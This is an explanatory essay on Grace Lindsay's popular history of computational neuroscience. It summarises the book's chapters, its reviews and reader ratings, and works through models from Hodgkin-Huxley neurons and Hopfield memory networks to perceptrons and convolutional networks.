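# Grace Lindsay's "Models of the Mind" and its account of mathematical neuroscience

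## The book, its argument and its reviews

*Models of the Mind* is a popular history of computational neuroscience, the study of brains through mathematics and computer simulation. Its author, Grace Lindsay, works in that field. Bloomsbury Sigma, a popular-science imprint, published the book in Britain on 4 March 2021, according to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Modelling the mind with mathematics* (2021), and in the United States on 4 May, according to NetGalley's page for *Models of the Mind*. It has about 400 pages and twelve chapters, and nearly all of its equations are in an appendix.

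A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own. Most neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Neurons influence one another through junctions called synapses, whose strength can change. According to the publisher's description of the book, the human brain has 85 billion neurons and over 100 trillion synapses, or more than a thousand synapses for each neuron. A mathematical model is a set of equations or rules that describes how a system works precisely enough to test. An artificial neural network is a program made of simple connected units, and it usually learns the strengths of its connections.

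Lindsay was studying neuroscience and philosophy at the University of Pittsburgh, and doubted that mathematics had much to offer the study of the mind, when she went to a talk by Brent Doiron, a mathematician there who studies networks of brain cells. "We do actually need math to understand the brain," she recalled concluding, in Pitt Magazine's *Math on the Mind* (2023). She dropped philosophy and took courses in mathematics and computer science. After a year at the Bernstein Center in Freiburg, she went to Columbia University, where she built models of attention in Ken Miller's laboratory and received her doctorate in 2018. She then held a fellowship at University College London and is now an assistant professor of psychology and data science at New York University. Her laboratory there uses artificial neural networks as models of how brains process information, according to The Transmitter's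 profile *Grace Lindsay*.

Each chapter of *Models of the Mind* takes one topic and covers its history, the concepts that connect the mathematics to the brain, and the state of current research. Bookbot lists the chapter titles, and two long reader reviews on Goodreads identify the mathematical tools covered in most of the chapters. One review is by Ben Zimmerman, who helps run a neuroscience book club, and the other is by an unnamed reader in May 2021.

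| Chapter | Problem | Main mathematical tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Spherical Cows | Why model a brain at all | Modelling in general |
| 2. How Neurons Get Their Spike | How a cell produces a spike | Circuit theory, differential equations |
| 3. Learning to Compute | How connected neurons could calculate | Logic, early learning machines |
| 4. Making and Maintaining Memories | Storage and recall | Networks that settle into stable patterns |
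| 5. Excitation and Inhibition | Balance and rhythm in large circuits | Oscillations, chaos theory |
| 6. Stages of Sight | Recognising what the eye sees | Convolution (one small filter passed over a whole image) |
| 7. Cracking the Neural Code | What spikes convey | Claude Shannon's information theory |
| 8. Movement in Low Dimensions | What the motor cortex controls | Mechanics, methods for reducing many variables to a few |
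| 9. From Structure to Function | What wiring reveals | Graph theory (the mathematics of networks) |
| 10. Making Rational Decisions | Judgement under uncertainty | Probability, Bayes' rule |
| 11. How Rewards Guide Actions | Learning from reward | Reinforcement learning |
| 12. Grand Unified Theories of the Brain | The brain as a whole | The free energy principle and its rivals |

### The case for models

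When the book came out, Lindsay said that the brain "cannot be understood through words alone". This is plausible because words can explain how one cause leads to one effect, but they are poorly suited to thousands of cells that excite and suppress one another in loops, so that every effect alters its own cause. Equations can represent all these interactions, and a computer can calculate the consequences. In that sense, as Lindsay puts it, mathematics allows scientists "to extend our cognition".

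Describing a theory in words also makes it easy to leave out details. According to Zimmerman, the first chapter presents mathematics as a source of precise definitions and strict rules for manipulating abstract quantities. Lindsay's own research on attention, which DeBakcsy (2025) describes for general readers in *Achtung, Brainy*, shows why this precision is useful. She was testing a theory by Stefan Treue and Julio Martinez-Trujillo. Suppose a person has to press a button whenever something green appears on a screen. According to the theory, the brain amplifies the neurons that respond strongly to green and damps those that do not. The theory can be stated in words without specifying how large the amplification is, whether the damping is equally strong, or at which stage of visual processing either one happens, but a working model has to include these details.

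Once a modeller has chosen the assumptions, the model produces numbers that an experimenter can check, and a wrong number means at least one assumption is wrong. Blohm, Kording and Schrater (2020), in *A How-to-Model Guide for Neuroscience*, reached much the same view a year before the book appeared, after guiding many students through modelling exercises at a summer school. They list several uses for models, including driving hypotheses, making assumptions explicit, drawing scattered knowledge together and predicting the results of experiments.

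Models also allow experiments that would be extremely hard to do cleanly in an animal, such as switching on attention at one stage of vision while holding every other stage fixed. Lindsay put the attention theory into a convolutional neural network, which applies the same small feature detectors across a whole image, layer after layer. She tested whether it could tell if a particular object was in a blended picture. Without attention, the network was correct more than half the time. Its accuracy rose when she added the amplification, which she tried at different layers.

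Being able to add and remove parts of a model also helps to show which parts matter. Alasdair Hunter, who reviewed the book for the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications (IMA), picks out the memory network that the physicist John Hopfield devised in 1982. Its units take only two values, and any two of them influence each other equally strongly, which real neurons do not generally do. The network still recovers a whole memory from a fragment, so this kind of recall does not depend on the detail that Hopfield left out. Hunter calls it "a successful example of a model proving a principle". The principle is that a network can store memories in this way, but experiments on brains are needed to find out whether the brain does.

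### Simplicity against detail

Zimmerman reports that Lindsay warns of two temptations in applying mathematics to the real world: to oversimplify, and to prefer a theory because it is beautiful. The title "Spherical Cows" refers to an old joke about a theorist who, asked to help a dairy farmer, begins by assuming that the cow is a sphere. The notes to her interview with the New Books Network (2025), four years after the book's publication, describe a constant back-and-forth in which mathematicians simplify a complicated phenomenon and some specific biological detail then turns out to matter.

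Physicists have simplified a great deal with success, and *From reductionism to realism* (2025), a perspective article on mathematical models of living things, gives one reason why neuroscientists may not be able to do the same. Matter consists of protons, neutrons and electrons, and all electrons are interchangeable. A biological system has many different kinds of elements, so averaging over them is much less safe. The article acknowledges that mathematical biology has had real successes, but says they are often isolated and apply only to one system or process.

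Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, explain why including every detail in a model might disappoint. A simulation of a circuit could be accurate down to the ion channels, the pores through which charged particles cross a cell's membrane. But if running it were the only way to predict what the animal does, nobody would claim to understand the behaviour. Gao and Ganguli would rather have a hierarchy of simpler models at several levels of detail, each able to predict something worth predicting. This seems right as an account of understanding, but it does not tell a modeller which details to drop, and most of the arguments in the field begin with that choice.

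*Cognitive computational neuroscience*, a 2018 review article, places the models it reviews on a map with two axes, one for how closely a model resembles real neural tissue and the other for how well it captures cognition. On the whole, models that do well on one do poorly on the other, although biology sometimes suggests a design that also performs a task better. The map is a sketch that isn't based on measurements, but it fits the plan of Lindsay's book rather well. The early chapters focus on cells, and Zimmerman noticed that by the time the book reaches rational behaviour, neurons have mostly disappeared from the models. He wondered whether they would return once scientists knew enough about the brain.

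The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta takes this point further than Lindsay. In *BI 186 Mazviita Chirimuuta* (2024), a Brain Inspired interview about her book on simplification in neuroscience, she argues that models, mathematics and analogies all strip away detail to leave something people can understand. If so, a model's clarity depends partly on the people who made it. Hunter reports that Lindsay reaches a more practical conclusion, that neuroscience has learned much from borrowed physics and mathematics, but further progress will need mathematics developed for the brain's particular intricacy.

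### Reviews and readers

The reviews were warm. Hunter found the book "lively and readable" and thought that one with so few equations could easily have failed in other hands; the chapter on reward was one of his favourites. Brian Clegg gave it five stars on the review website Popular Science (unrelated to the American magazine) and called it "a remarkable book". Rox Middleton, in the British newspaper the Morning Star, described it as "extremely thorough and wide-ranging". Bill Benzon reviewed it for the online magazine 3 Quarks Daily and then explained his approach on his blog New Savanna (2021). He had read the book as philosophy in the old, broad sense of trying to see how everything fits together, and as a step towards freeing the study of mind from the legacy of Descartes. That frame is largely Benzon's own, and he says that the book did not grow out of the questions that academic philosophers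 of mind ask.

None of these four reviews appeared in a scholarly journal. Hunter's, the closest to a professional assessment, appeared on the institute's website. Specialists have commented on the book elsewhere. When the Norwegian physicist Gaute Einevoll started a podcast on theoretical neuroscience in October 2023, he made the book the subject of the first episode, *On models of the mind*, and wrote in the episode description that he could think of no more suitable guest than its author. He meant the podcast primarily for students and researchers in the field, so this is a stronger compliment than it would be on a general science programme. In an endorsement printed by the bookseller The Nile, Larry Abbott, a leading theorist at Columbia, called the book "an anthology of the scientific poetry" behind modern ideas of the brain. His praise carries somewhat less weight because he belongs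 to the centre where Lindsay took her doctorate.

Readers on Goodreads agree with the critics. On 31 July 2026 the book had an average of 4.36 from 726 ratings there: 376 of five stars, 250 of four, 86 of three, 14 of two and none of one. A copy of the page from 7 February 2026 showed 685 ratings and the same average. But these are people who chose to pick up a book on the mathematics of the brain and then to rate it, and several say that they work in neuroscience. Others who gave up on it early may never have rated it. Clegg's review also appears there word for word, so counting critics and readers separately counts him twice. Lindsay told Pitt Magazine that she did not want readers who fear mathematics to be afraid of this book, but the ratings give almost no evidence of how such readers got on.

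The reviewers' complaints are more informative than their star ratings. Clegg thought the book was a little too long, named too many people and covered too many brain functions. He also disliked the choice of final chapter. The unnamed reader of May 2021 complained that it treats every idea only at the most basic level. Both reviewers were objecting to the book's breadth, and a book on six topics could have been both shorter and deeper. Twelve chapters in 400 pages leave about 33 pages each for the biology, the mathematics and the lives of the scientists.

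Lindsay set out to show newcomers a whole approach to the brain, and the book's wide range suits that purpose. One reader found in it almost every family of models that an introductory course would cover. The book was also useful to some people already in the field. In *Fascinating, intelligent, and accessible*, Garside writes as a practising computational neuroscientist without formal training in the field, and says that the book filled in the bigger picture. Members of Zimmerman's book club split about evenly between those who wanted less mathematics and experimental detail and those who wanted more. He took this as a sign that the balance was about right. That reading is generous, but the split does suggest that no single level of detail would have pleased everyone.

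Keeping equations out of the text has a clearer drawback. One reader who works in the field noticed long paragraphs that explain in words what a line of mathematics would express more easily. Another thought the appendix too brief to teach anyone who had not met the equations before. The book can therefore teach a novice what a model does and why someone wanted it, but only the beginnings of how to work with one.

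The May 2021 reader's most serious criticism is that Lindsay never gives her own view of how these approaches might add up to a science. Zimmerman, who admired the book, also thought the chapters were too loosely connected. Lindsay does have a view about method. She thinks that words cannot capture the brain and that borrowed mathematics will take neuroscience only so far. She does not try to combine the dozen tools into one theory, which seems to reflect the field accurately, since the successes of mathematical biology have been isolated. Zimmerman found it refreshing that she described the important debates fairly without taking sides. A reader can still reasonably wish she had said which of the models she finds most promising.

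## How the book explains neurons, memory and decisions

### The neuron as a circuit

A single neuron is the easiest place to see how much a modeller can afford to leave out. The membrane around the cell keeps charged particles apart, so it stores charge as a capacitor does. Some of the charge leaks across, as it would through a resistor. The leaky integrate-and-fire model consists of this circuit and one extra rule. If V is the voltage across the membrane, V_rest its value when nothing disturbs the cell, I the incoming current and R the membrane's resistance, then

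τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards rest and the second pushes it up. The time constant τ (tau), the resistance multiplied by the capacitance, sets how quickly the voltage responds. The extra rule is that when V reaches a threshold, the modeller records a spike and resets V to its resting value.

If a steady current starts at time zero, the voltage above rest is RI(1 − e^(−t/τ)), which climbs quickly and then levels off towards RI. If τ is 10 milliseconds, RI is 20 millivolts and the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest, the voltage has to climb three quarters of the way to RI, which takes 10 × ln 4, or about 13.9 milliseconds. The cell then fires and the climb restarts from rest, so it fires about 72 times a second. With RI at 16 millivolts, the time to fire doubles to 27.7 milliseconds, and at 15 or below the cell never fires.

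According to the publisher's description on Goodreads, Lindsay's history starts with experiments on frog legs in the late eighteenth century. The French physiologist Louis Lapicque was still using frogs in 1907 to find out how strong and how long an electric pulse had to be to excite a nerve. To get pulses of a few milliseconds, he fired a bullet that closed the circuit at one wire and broke it at the next. Brunel and van Rossum (2007) point out in *Lapicque's 1907 paper* that he described only the leaky capacitor, although he often gets the credit for the whole integrate-and-fire model. He proposed nothing about how a nerve produces a spike or resets afterwards. Richard Stein, Bruce Knight and others analysed the full model in the 1960s. Lapicque's equation did not fit his own data very well, but it connected the timing of excitation to the resistance and capacitance of the membrane.

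The integrate-and-fire model cannot explain why a neuron spikes, because it leaves out the spike itself and the modeller sets the threshold and the reset by hand. This simplification is reasonable for studying when cells fire and how thousands of them affect one another. Brunel and van Rossum report that theorists adopted the model widely from the 1990s because it takes little computation to simulate and can sometimes be solved on paper.

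Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley answered that question for the giant nerve fibre of the squid. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, divided the current through the membrane into a part that charges the capacitor, a flow of potassium, a flow of sodium and a small leak:

I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴(V − V_K) + g_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + g_L(V − V_L)

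C is the capacitance. Each g is a conductance, a measure of how easily one kind of charged particle can cross, and V_K, V_Na and V_L are the voltages at which each flow stops. The new variables n, m and h vary between 0 and 1 and scale the conductances up and down. Each follows an equation of the form dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn, in which the rates α and β depend on the voltage. A rise in voltage quickly increases m. Sodium then flows in and raises the voltage further, which increases m again, and this feedback produces the upstroke of the spike. More slowly, h falls and shuts off the sodium flow while n rises and lets potassium out, so the voltage drops. For a short time afterwards, h is still low and n still high, and the fibre cannot fire again. The equations produce the threshold, the spike and the recovery without a reset rule.

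Hodgkin and Huxley had fitted these equations to experiments in which they held the voltage fixed and measured the current. They then used the equations, without further adjustment, to calculate how a spike would travel along a fibre whose voltage was free to change. They guessed a speed and worked through the equations step by step. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage headed towards plus or minus infinity, and they had to guess again. They arrived at 18.8 metres per second, and the speed measured in a real fibre was 21.2. An error of 11 per cent is impressive because the speed had not been used in the fitting.

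Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that equations of a very different form would probably have worked as well, so the success of their own was not evidence for the physical mechanism they had in mind. They raised n to the fourth power because a fifth or sixth power, though it might have fit the data better, did not seem worth the extra complication. According to *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, none of their papers mentioned ion channels. Because their equations left out the molecules, they could explain the spike before anyone had shown what the sodium and potassium passed through.

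### Hopfield's memory network

Hopfield left out nearly everything that Hodgkin and Huxley had included in their model of the neuron. He knew from physics that many simple atoms can together produce magnetism, which no single atom explains. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) asked whether memory might arise from many simple neurons in the same way. Each unit in his network is either active (+1) or silent (−1). He mostly wrote the silent state as 0, but he also gave the −1 version, which makes the arithmetic easier.

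To store a pattern, the modeller gives each pair of units a weight of +1 if the two have the same value in the pattern and −1 if they differ. To store several patterns, the modeller adds together the weights for each. No unit connects to itself. The scheme resembles the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that joint activity lastingly changes the connection between neurons. To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged version of it and updates one unit at a time, in random order. Each update multiplies every other unit's value by the weight between that unit and the one being updated, then sums the results. The updated unit becomes +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative.

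Take four units and store (+1, −1, +1, −1). Units 1 and 3 match, and so do units 2 and 4, so those two pairs have a weight of +1 and the other four pairs have −1. Now flip the second unit, which gives (+1, +1, +1, −1). Its summed input is

(−1)(+1) + (−1)(+1) + (+1)(−1) = −3

The sum is negative, so the unit returns to −1, which restores the pattern. Each of the other three units receives an input with the same sign as its current value, so none of them changes, whichever unit updates first.

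The stored pattern is an attractor, a stable pattern of activity that the network settles into from nearby starting points. The network can therefore recall a whole memory from a fragment. Hopfield's example was recovering the full reference to a physics article from one author's name and the year. A network can also have attractors that nobody intended as memories. The four-unit network has one at the mirror image of the stored pattern, (−1, +1, −1, +1). If two of the four units are wrong, the starting point is halfway between the memory and its mirror image, and the order in which the units update determines which one the network reaches.

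Every new pattern changes the same weights and so disturbs the old ones. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, a network that stored five patterns almost always recalled them exactly. When it stored fifteen, about half came back with fewer than five errors and the rest changed into quite different patterns. He estimated the limit at about 0.15 patterns per unit. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated it as 0.138 for very large networks that store random patterns, or about 138 patterns for 1,000 units. At that limit about 1.5 per cent of the units in a recalled pattern are wrong, and just beyond it useful recall collapses. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, stresses that 0.138 does not apply to memory in general, because other learning rules and kinds of pattern give different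 limits. Blends of three stored patterns can also become stable, which creates false memories.

### What symmetry made possible

Hopfield knew that the equal influence between his units was unrealistic, since a neuron may receive a synapse from a cell to which it sends nothing back. He assumed this symmetry because it let him assign an energy to every state of the network:

E = −Σ w_ij s_i s_j, summed over all pairs of units

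Here s_i and s_j are the values of two units and w_ij is the weight between them. In the example, the energy is 0 for the damaged pattern and −6 for the restored one. When a unit flips, only the terms that contain it change. With symmetric weights, those terms depend on the same summed input that determined the flip, so every flip lowers the energy. The network has a finite number of states, so the energy cannot keep falling for ever and the units must eventually stop changing. The proof also requires that units change one at a time. Dehghani notes that if they all change at once, even a symmetric network can alternate for ever between two states.

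The energy has the same form as that of a magnetic material, in which neighbouring atoms push each other to line up or to point in opposite directions. Physicists already had methods for such materials, and Amit and colleagues used them to calculate the capacity. Shun-ichi Amari, James Anderson and Teuvo Kohonen, among others, had built associative memories before 1982. In Dehghani's account, Hopfield's contribution was to combine the neural model, the physics and the computation in one system.

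Connections in the brain are not symmetric, so the result could have been an artefact of assuming that they were. Hopfield tested this by deleting one direction of every two-way connection. The network made more errors but still had stable memories. He also gave 30 units random asymmetric weights, and they usually settled, though they occasionally cycled or wandered among a few similar states. The proof requires symmetry, but a network can behave much as the proof describes without it. In *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties* (1984), Hopfield showed that units with a continuous range of activity work much like on-off ones. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) reports experiments in which a newer kind of memory network also had stable recall without symmetry.

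Symmetry rules out sequences, such as the rhythm of walking, which brains plainly produce. Hopfield added asymmetric terms to make one memory lead to the next, but could not get beyond four steps. Kumar, Khina and colleagues (2026) proved in *Beyond Fixed Points* that asymmetric networks of on-off units can hold an enormous number of long repeating sequences. In a large enough network, a sequence survives even if noise flips almost half of the units. However, the units in these networks all update at the same moment, an arrangement Hopfield had rejected because he saw no evidence of such synchrony in the brain.

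Experiments on real brains should test whether groups of neurons have attractors, whatever their exact wiring. Researchers have also used the idea beyond memory, to study how cells become specialised and how molecules assemble themselves (reviewed in Yampolskaya and Mehta, *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, 2025). In October 2024 Hopfield shared the Nobel Prize in Physics equally with Geoffrey Hinton, who had built a learning machine on Hopfield's network. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the prize for work that made machine learning possible (*They trained artificial neural networks using physics*, 2024), so it is not much evidence that brains store memories as attractors.

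### From circuits to perception

Hopfield's units settle into a stable state, but neurons in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, keep firing at irregular intervals. This is puzzling under the integrate-and-fire model. Suppose that about 100 excitatory pulses reach a cell within 10 milliseconds and that each adds half a millivolt. If they arrive independently, their number varies by about 10, the square root of 100, so the total is 50 millivolts, give or take 5. That is far above a threshold of 15 millivolts, so the cell should fire fast and at nearly regular intervals. If 80 inhibitory pulses also arrive and each subtracts half a millivolt, the average drops to 10 millivolts, below the threshold, while the random variation grows to nearly 7. The cell now fires only when random variation pushes it over the threshold. In 1996 Carl van Vreeswijk and Haim Sompolinsky showed that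 large random networks can reach this balance without fine tuning, because extra excitation also drives the inhibitory cells. The activity is chaotic, so a tiny change in one cell soon alters the pattern throughout the network. Their units were simple on-off switches with random connections, which showed that irregular firing requires neither complicated cells nor outside noise. If inhibition lags behind excitation, the interaction between the two can also produce rhythms.

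Neurons fire irregularly, so it isn't obvious how much their spikes can convey. In 1948 Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, published a way to measure information. If the possible signals have probabilities p, their average information in bits is H = −Σ p log₂ p. A cell that is equally likely to fire or stay silent in each 10-millisecond window can convey one bit per window, and a cell that fires in one window out of ten can convey at most 0.47. To find out how much of this information is about the outside world, an experimenter repeats the same stimulus and subtracts the variation that remains in the response. The measure also clarifies an old dispute, which Lindsay discussed on Brain Inspired, over whether neurons signal by their rate of firing or by the timing of their spikes. Two spikes can fall into ten windows in 45 ways. In a rate code, all 45 carry the same message,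 while a timing code could use them to convey up to 5.5 more bits. Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that sensory neurons code efficiently by cutting out repetition. For example, neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so an eye that signals differences wastes fewer spikes. Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his measure, so it works equally well for telephones and neurons. For the same reason, it shows how much the rest of the brain could learn from a spike train, but not how much it uses.

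Researchers have long disagreed about whether cells in the motor cortex, which helps control the muscles, represent force, direction or something else. Single cells often seem to reflect several of these at once. An alternative is to treat the activity of many cells as one point in a space with a dimension for each cell, and look for the few directions in which the point moves most. If three cells fire at rates of 10 + x, 20 + 2x and 30 − x, a single number, x, describes all three. Real recordings don't fit such a pattern exactly, but methods such as principal component analysis often find that a few numbers capture most of the variation in a hundred cells. This can reveal patterns that no single cell shows. If a muscle responds to the sum of two cells' activity, one can speed up while the other slows down by the same amount, and the muscle stays still. An animal could prepare a movement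 in this way without starting it. The method leaves out the identity of individual cells and any variation too small to register. Gao and Ganguli, who argued for simpler models at several levels, also warned that simple tasks limit how varied the activity can be. If a monkey only reaches for a few targets, its motor cortex may look simpler than it is.

Graph theory leaves out neural activity and reduces a brain to nodes, which may be neurons or whole regions, and the connections between them. In *The physics of brain network structure, function, and control*, Lynn and Bassett (2018) explain that brain networks form tightly connected clusters, yet only a few steps separate most pairs of nodes, a combination called a small world. Some nodes are hubs, with many connections that link distant clusters. Researchers have mapped the connections among all 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*,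 and in 2024 a large consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has roughly 140,000. How function arises from such wiring is still, in Lynn and Bassett's words, "one of the fundamental open questions of brain science". In the four-unit memory network, for example, every unit connects to every other, whatever pattern the network stores. Changing all the weights to +1 changes the stored pattern to (+1, +1, +1, +1) but leaves the diagram of connections the same. A wiring diagram without the strength and sign of each synapse can therefore rule out some functions but cannot identify the right one. Even with that information, a researcher would need to know how each cell responds to its input.

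With Bayes' rule, the models move from wiring to behaviour. The rule gives the probability of a cause in the light of some evidence:

P(cause | evidence) = P(evidence | cause) × P(cause) / P(evidence)

P(cause), the prior, is how likely the cause was before the evidence came in. A disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. If bumps and dents are equally common and light comes from above nine times in ten, there is a 90 per cent chance that the disc is a bump, and people do tend to see a bump. The rule also shows how to combine the senses. Suppose an object looks 10 centimetres wide, with a typical error of 1, and feels 12 centimetres wide, with a typical error of 2. Sight should then count four times as much as touch, which gives 10.4 centimetres, and this combined estimate is more reliable than either alone. In 2002 Marc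 Ernst and Martin Banks found that people weigh sight and touch in roughly this way, and rely more on touch as the picture gets worse. These models leave out neurons, so they can show that perception is close to the best possible but not how a brain achieves it. They also leave the modeller free to choose the prior, and a convenient choice can make almost any behaviour look rational, so it helps to test the prior separately. Rory Fox, who reviewed an advance copy on Goodreads, reports that Lindsay describes an experiment on chicks raised from hatching with light from below. Their reactions suggested that they had partly inherited the expectation of light from above.

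## How neuroscience and AI shaped each other in the book's account

Physicists, engineers and statisticians developed most of the mathematics in these models without brains in mind. But several methods of artificial intelligence (AI) began as ideas about neurons or animals, became engineering tools, and later returned to neuroscience as theories of the brain. In his review for the IMA, Hunter describes this mutual influence as one of the book's themes.

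### Logic, learning and a loss of clarity

Almost forty years before Hopfield's memory network, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts, then about twenty, published *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). The paper reduced the neuron to a device that either fires or stays silent. It fires if enough of its excitatory inputs are active and none of its inhibitory inputs are. A neuron with two excitatory inputs computes "A and B" if both must be active for it to fire, and "A or B" if one is enough. A neuron that fires unless an inhibitory input stops it computes "not A". Combinations of these three operations can express any statement of true-or-false logic, so a network of these neurons can be built to evaluate any such statement.

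McCulloch and Pitts also showed that many different assumptions about how neurons work are interchangeable. For any network that obeys one assumption, another network obeys the alternative and gives the same results, though perhaps not in the same time. The delay doesn't affect the logic, but it matters to a frog trying to catch a fly, so the proof justifies simple models of real brains less than it first seems to.

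In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio calls what Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943 "the very first artificial neural network". Their paper also influenced the design of ordinary computers. According to KubeDojo's *The Neural Abstraction*, it was the only work that John von Neumann cited in his 1945 plan for the EDVAC, one of the first computers to store its own program.

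McCulloch and Pitts had to choose every connection themselves. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, wanted a machine that could learn its connections from examples. The perceptron he built in the late 1950s had a 20 × 20 grid of light sensors, which fed a layer of intermediate units through fixed wires. Electric motors adjusted the strength of the connections from those units to the output units. Each output unit added up its weighted inputs and turned on if the total reached a threshold.

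The machine changed its weights only after a wrong answer. It lowered the weights of all active inputs if a unit came on when it should have stayed off, and raised them if the unit stayed off when it should have come on. Suppose two active inputs have weights of 0.4 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.6. The total is 0.7, so the unit comes on. If that is a mistake and each correction is 0.1, the weights drop to 0.3 and 0.2, and next time the total of 0.5 leaves the unit off. If some set of weights sorts all the examples correctly, this rule will find one after a finite number of corrections.

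For some tasks no such weights exist. The simplest example is a unit that should turn on only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Let the weights be a and b and the threshold T. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so T is greater than 0. With only one input on, the unit must turn on, so a and b must each be at least T. With both on, the total is a + b, which is at least 2T and therefore more than T, so the unit turns on when it should stay off.

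A second layer solves the problem. Both inputs connect with a weight of 1 to two middle units, P with a threshold of 1 and Q with a threshold of 2. P comes on if at least one input is on, and Q only if both are. The output unit has a threshold of 1 and weights of +1 from P and −1 from Q. Its total is 0 when neither input is on, 1 when one is, and 1 − 1 = 0 when both are.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out the limits of single-layer machines in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Adding a layer was easy, but training it was hard because Rosenblatt's rule compares a unit's output with the correct one, and the correct outputs for the middle units are unknown. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized in 1986, calculates how much each middle unit contributed to the error. It uses units whose output rises smoothly instead of jumping from off to on,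 so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the network's output.

Take an output unit that simply adds up its weighted inputs, and suppose its answer is 0.2 too high. A middle unit that feeds it with a weight of 3 changes the answer by three times any change in its own activity, so its share of the error is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. A middle unit with a weight of −1 has a share of −0.2, so it should become more active. For each weight coming into a middle unit, the algorithm then calculates

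change in weight = −η × share of error × slope × incoming signal

The slope is how steeply the unit's output rises with its input at that moment, and η (eta) is a small number that limits the size of each step. In a deeper network, the algorithm works backwards, calculating the shares in each layer from those in the layer after it.

Lindsay points out that networks that learn their weights are harder to interpret. P and Q have obvious meanings because a person chose their weights. Backpropagation can solve the same task with weights such as 5.1 and −4.7, and with middle units that match no named concept. A neuroscientist who uses a trained network as a model may therefore find it almost as puzzling as the brain tissue, though far easier to experiment on.

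### From the frog's eye to convolutional networks

In the late 1950s Oliver Selfridge, a computer scientist at the MIT Lincoln Laboratory, proposed a scheme called Pandemonium for recognizing written letters. Its simplest components each detect one feature, such as a horizontal bar or a corner. Other components add up the evidence for each letter, and a final one picks the letter with the most evidence.

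Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts looked for feature detectors in frogs. They recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve while moving objects in front of the animals, and reported in 1959 that the fibres did not just transmit the brightness of each point. Some responded to edges, some to dimming, and some to small, dark, rounded moving objects, which for a frog are usually insects. In the paper, they thanked Selfridge, whose work on pattern-recognising machines had helped prompt the study. Hunter uses the frog cells as his example of an idea that moved from computing into neuroscience. The recordings came from the output of the eye, so they support Selfridge's feature detectors better than his whole hierarchy.

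In *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, a review article published a year before the book, Lindsay (2020) traces the evidence for a hierarchy to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on cats. They found two main types of cell in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. A simple cell responds to a bar of light or dark at a particular angle and place. A complex cell also prefers one angle, but responds just as strongly if the bar is in any of several nearby places. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that a complex cell probably receives input from several simple cells that prefer the same angle in slightly different positions.

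In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima turned this idea into a working model, the Neocognitron. Its S-cells, named after simple cells, apply the same small grid of weights at every location in an image. Each C-cell, named after complex cells, combines S-cells that look for the same feature in different places. Fukushima stacked several pairs of S-cell and C-cell layers, so that later cells responded to combinations of earlier features.

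A single row of pixels shows how the two steps work together. Sliding the filter (−1, +1) along the row 0 1 1 1 1 gives 1, 0, 0, 0, where the 1 marks the change from dark to light. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0 0 1 1 1 and the filter gives 0, 1, 0, 0. Many modern networks then keep only the larger number in each neighbouring pair. Both rows now give 1, 0, so the network detects the edge and ignores the small shift.

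Using one filter everywhere also leaves far fewer weights to learn, because a 5 × 5 filter has 25 weights however large the image is. Sharing a filter matches the cat's visual system less closely, because the cells Hubel and Wiesel studied were not shifted copies of one another. Many of the regions to which the cells responded were lopsided, and the regions' widths ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field.

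The Neocognitron adjusted its weights through repeated exposure to unlabelled images. In 1989 researchers used backpropagation and labelled examples to train a small convolutional network to read handwritten digits. In 2012 an eight-layer network called AlexNet far outperformed its rivals on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into a thousand categories after training on more than a million images. Lindsay concludes that the features neuroscientists had found in the visual system could support vision, and that only suitable learning methods and data had been missing.

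Neuroscientists in turn used the networks as models of the brain. Lindsay explains that layers resembling simple and complex cells are not evidence that a network works like the visual system, because engineers designed them that way. Evidence has to come from a similarity that nobody built in, such as how individual neurons respond to particular pictures.

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) ran an early test of this in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They showed macaques 5,760 images of objects from eight categories, such as faces, chairs and boats, at varying sizes, positions and angles against unrelated backgrounds. They recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the highest stage of the pathway that recognises objects. They then ran the same images through thousands of small convolutional networks. For each recording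 site, they fitted a weighted combination of a network's outputs to the responses to some of the images, then used it to predict the responses to the rest.

Networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting the neurons' responses. The correlation was 0.55 among 2,016 networks with randomly chosen settings, and 0.78 among 2,043 that a search had tuned for recognition without using any neural data. The best of these tuned networks predicted the responses as well as networks that a separate search had tuned to predict them. This suggests that tuning the networks for recognition had led them towards a solution like the brain's.

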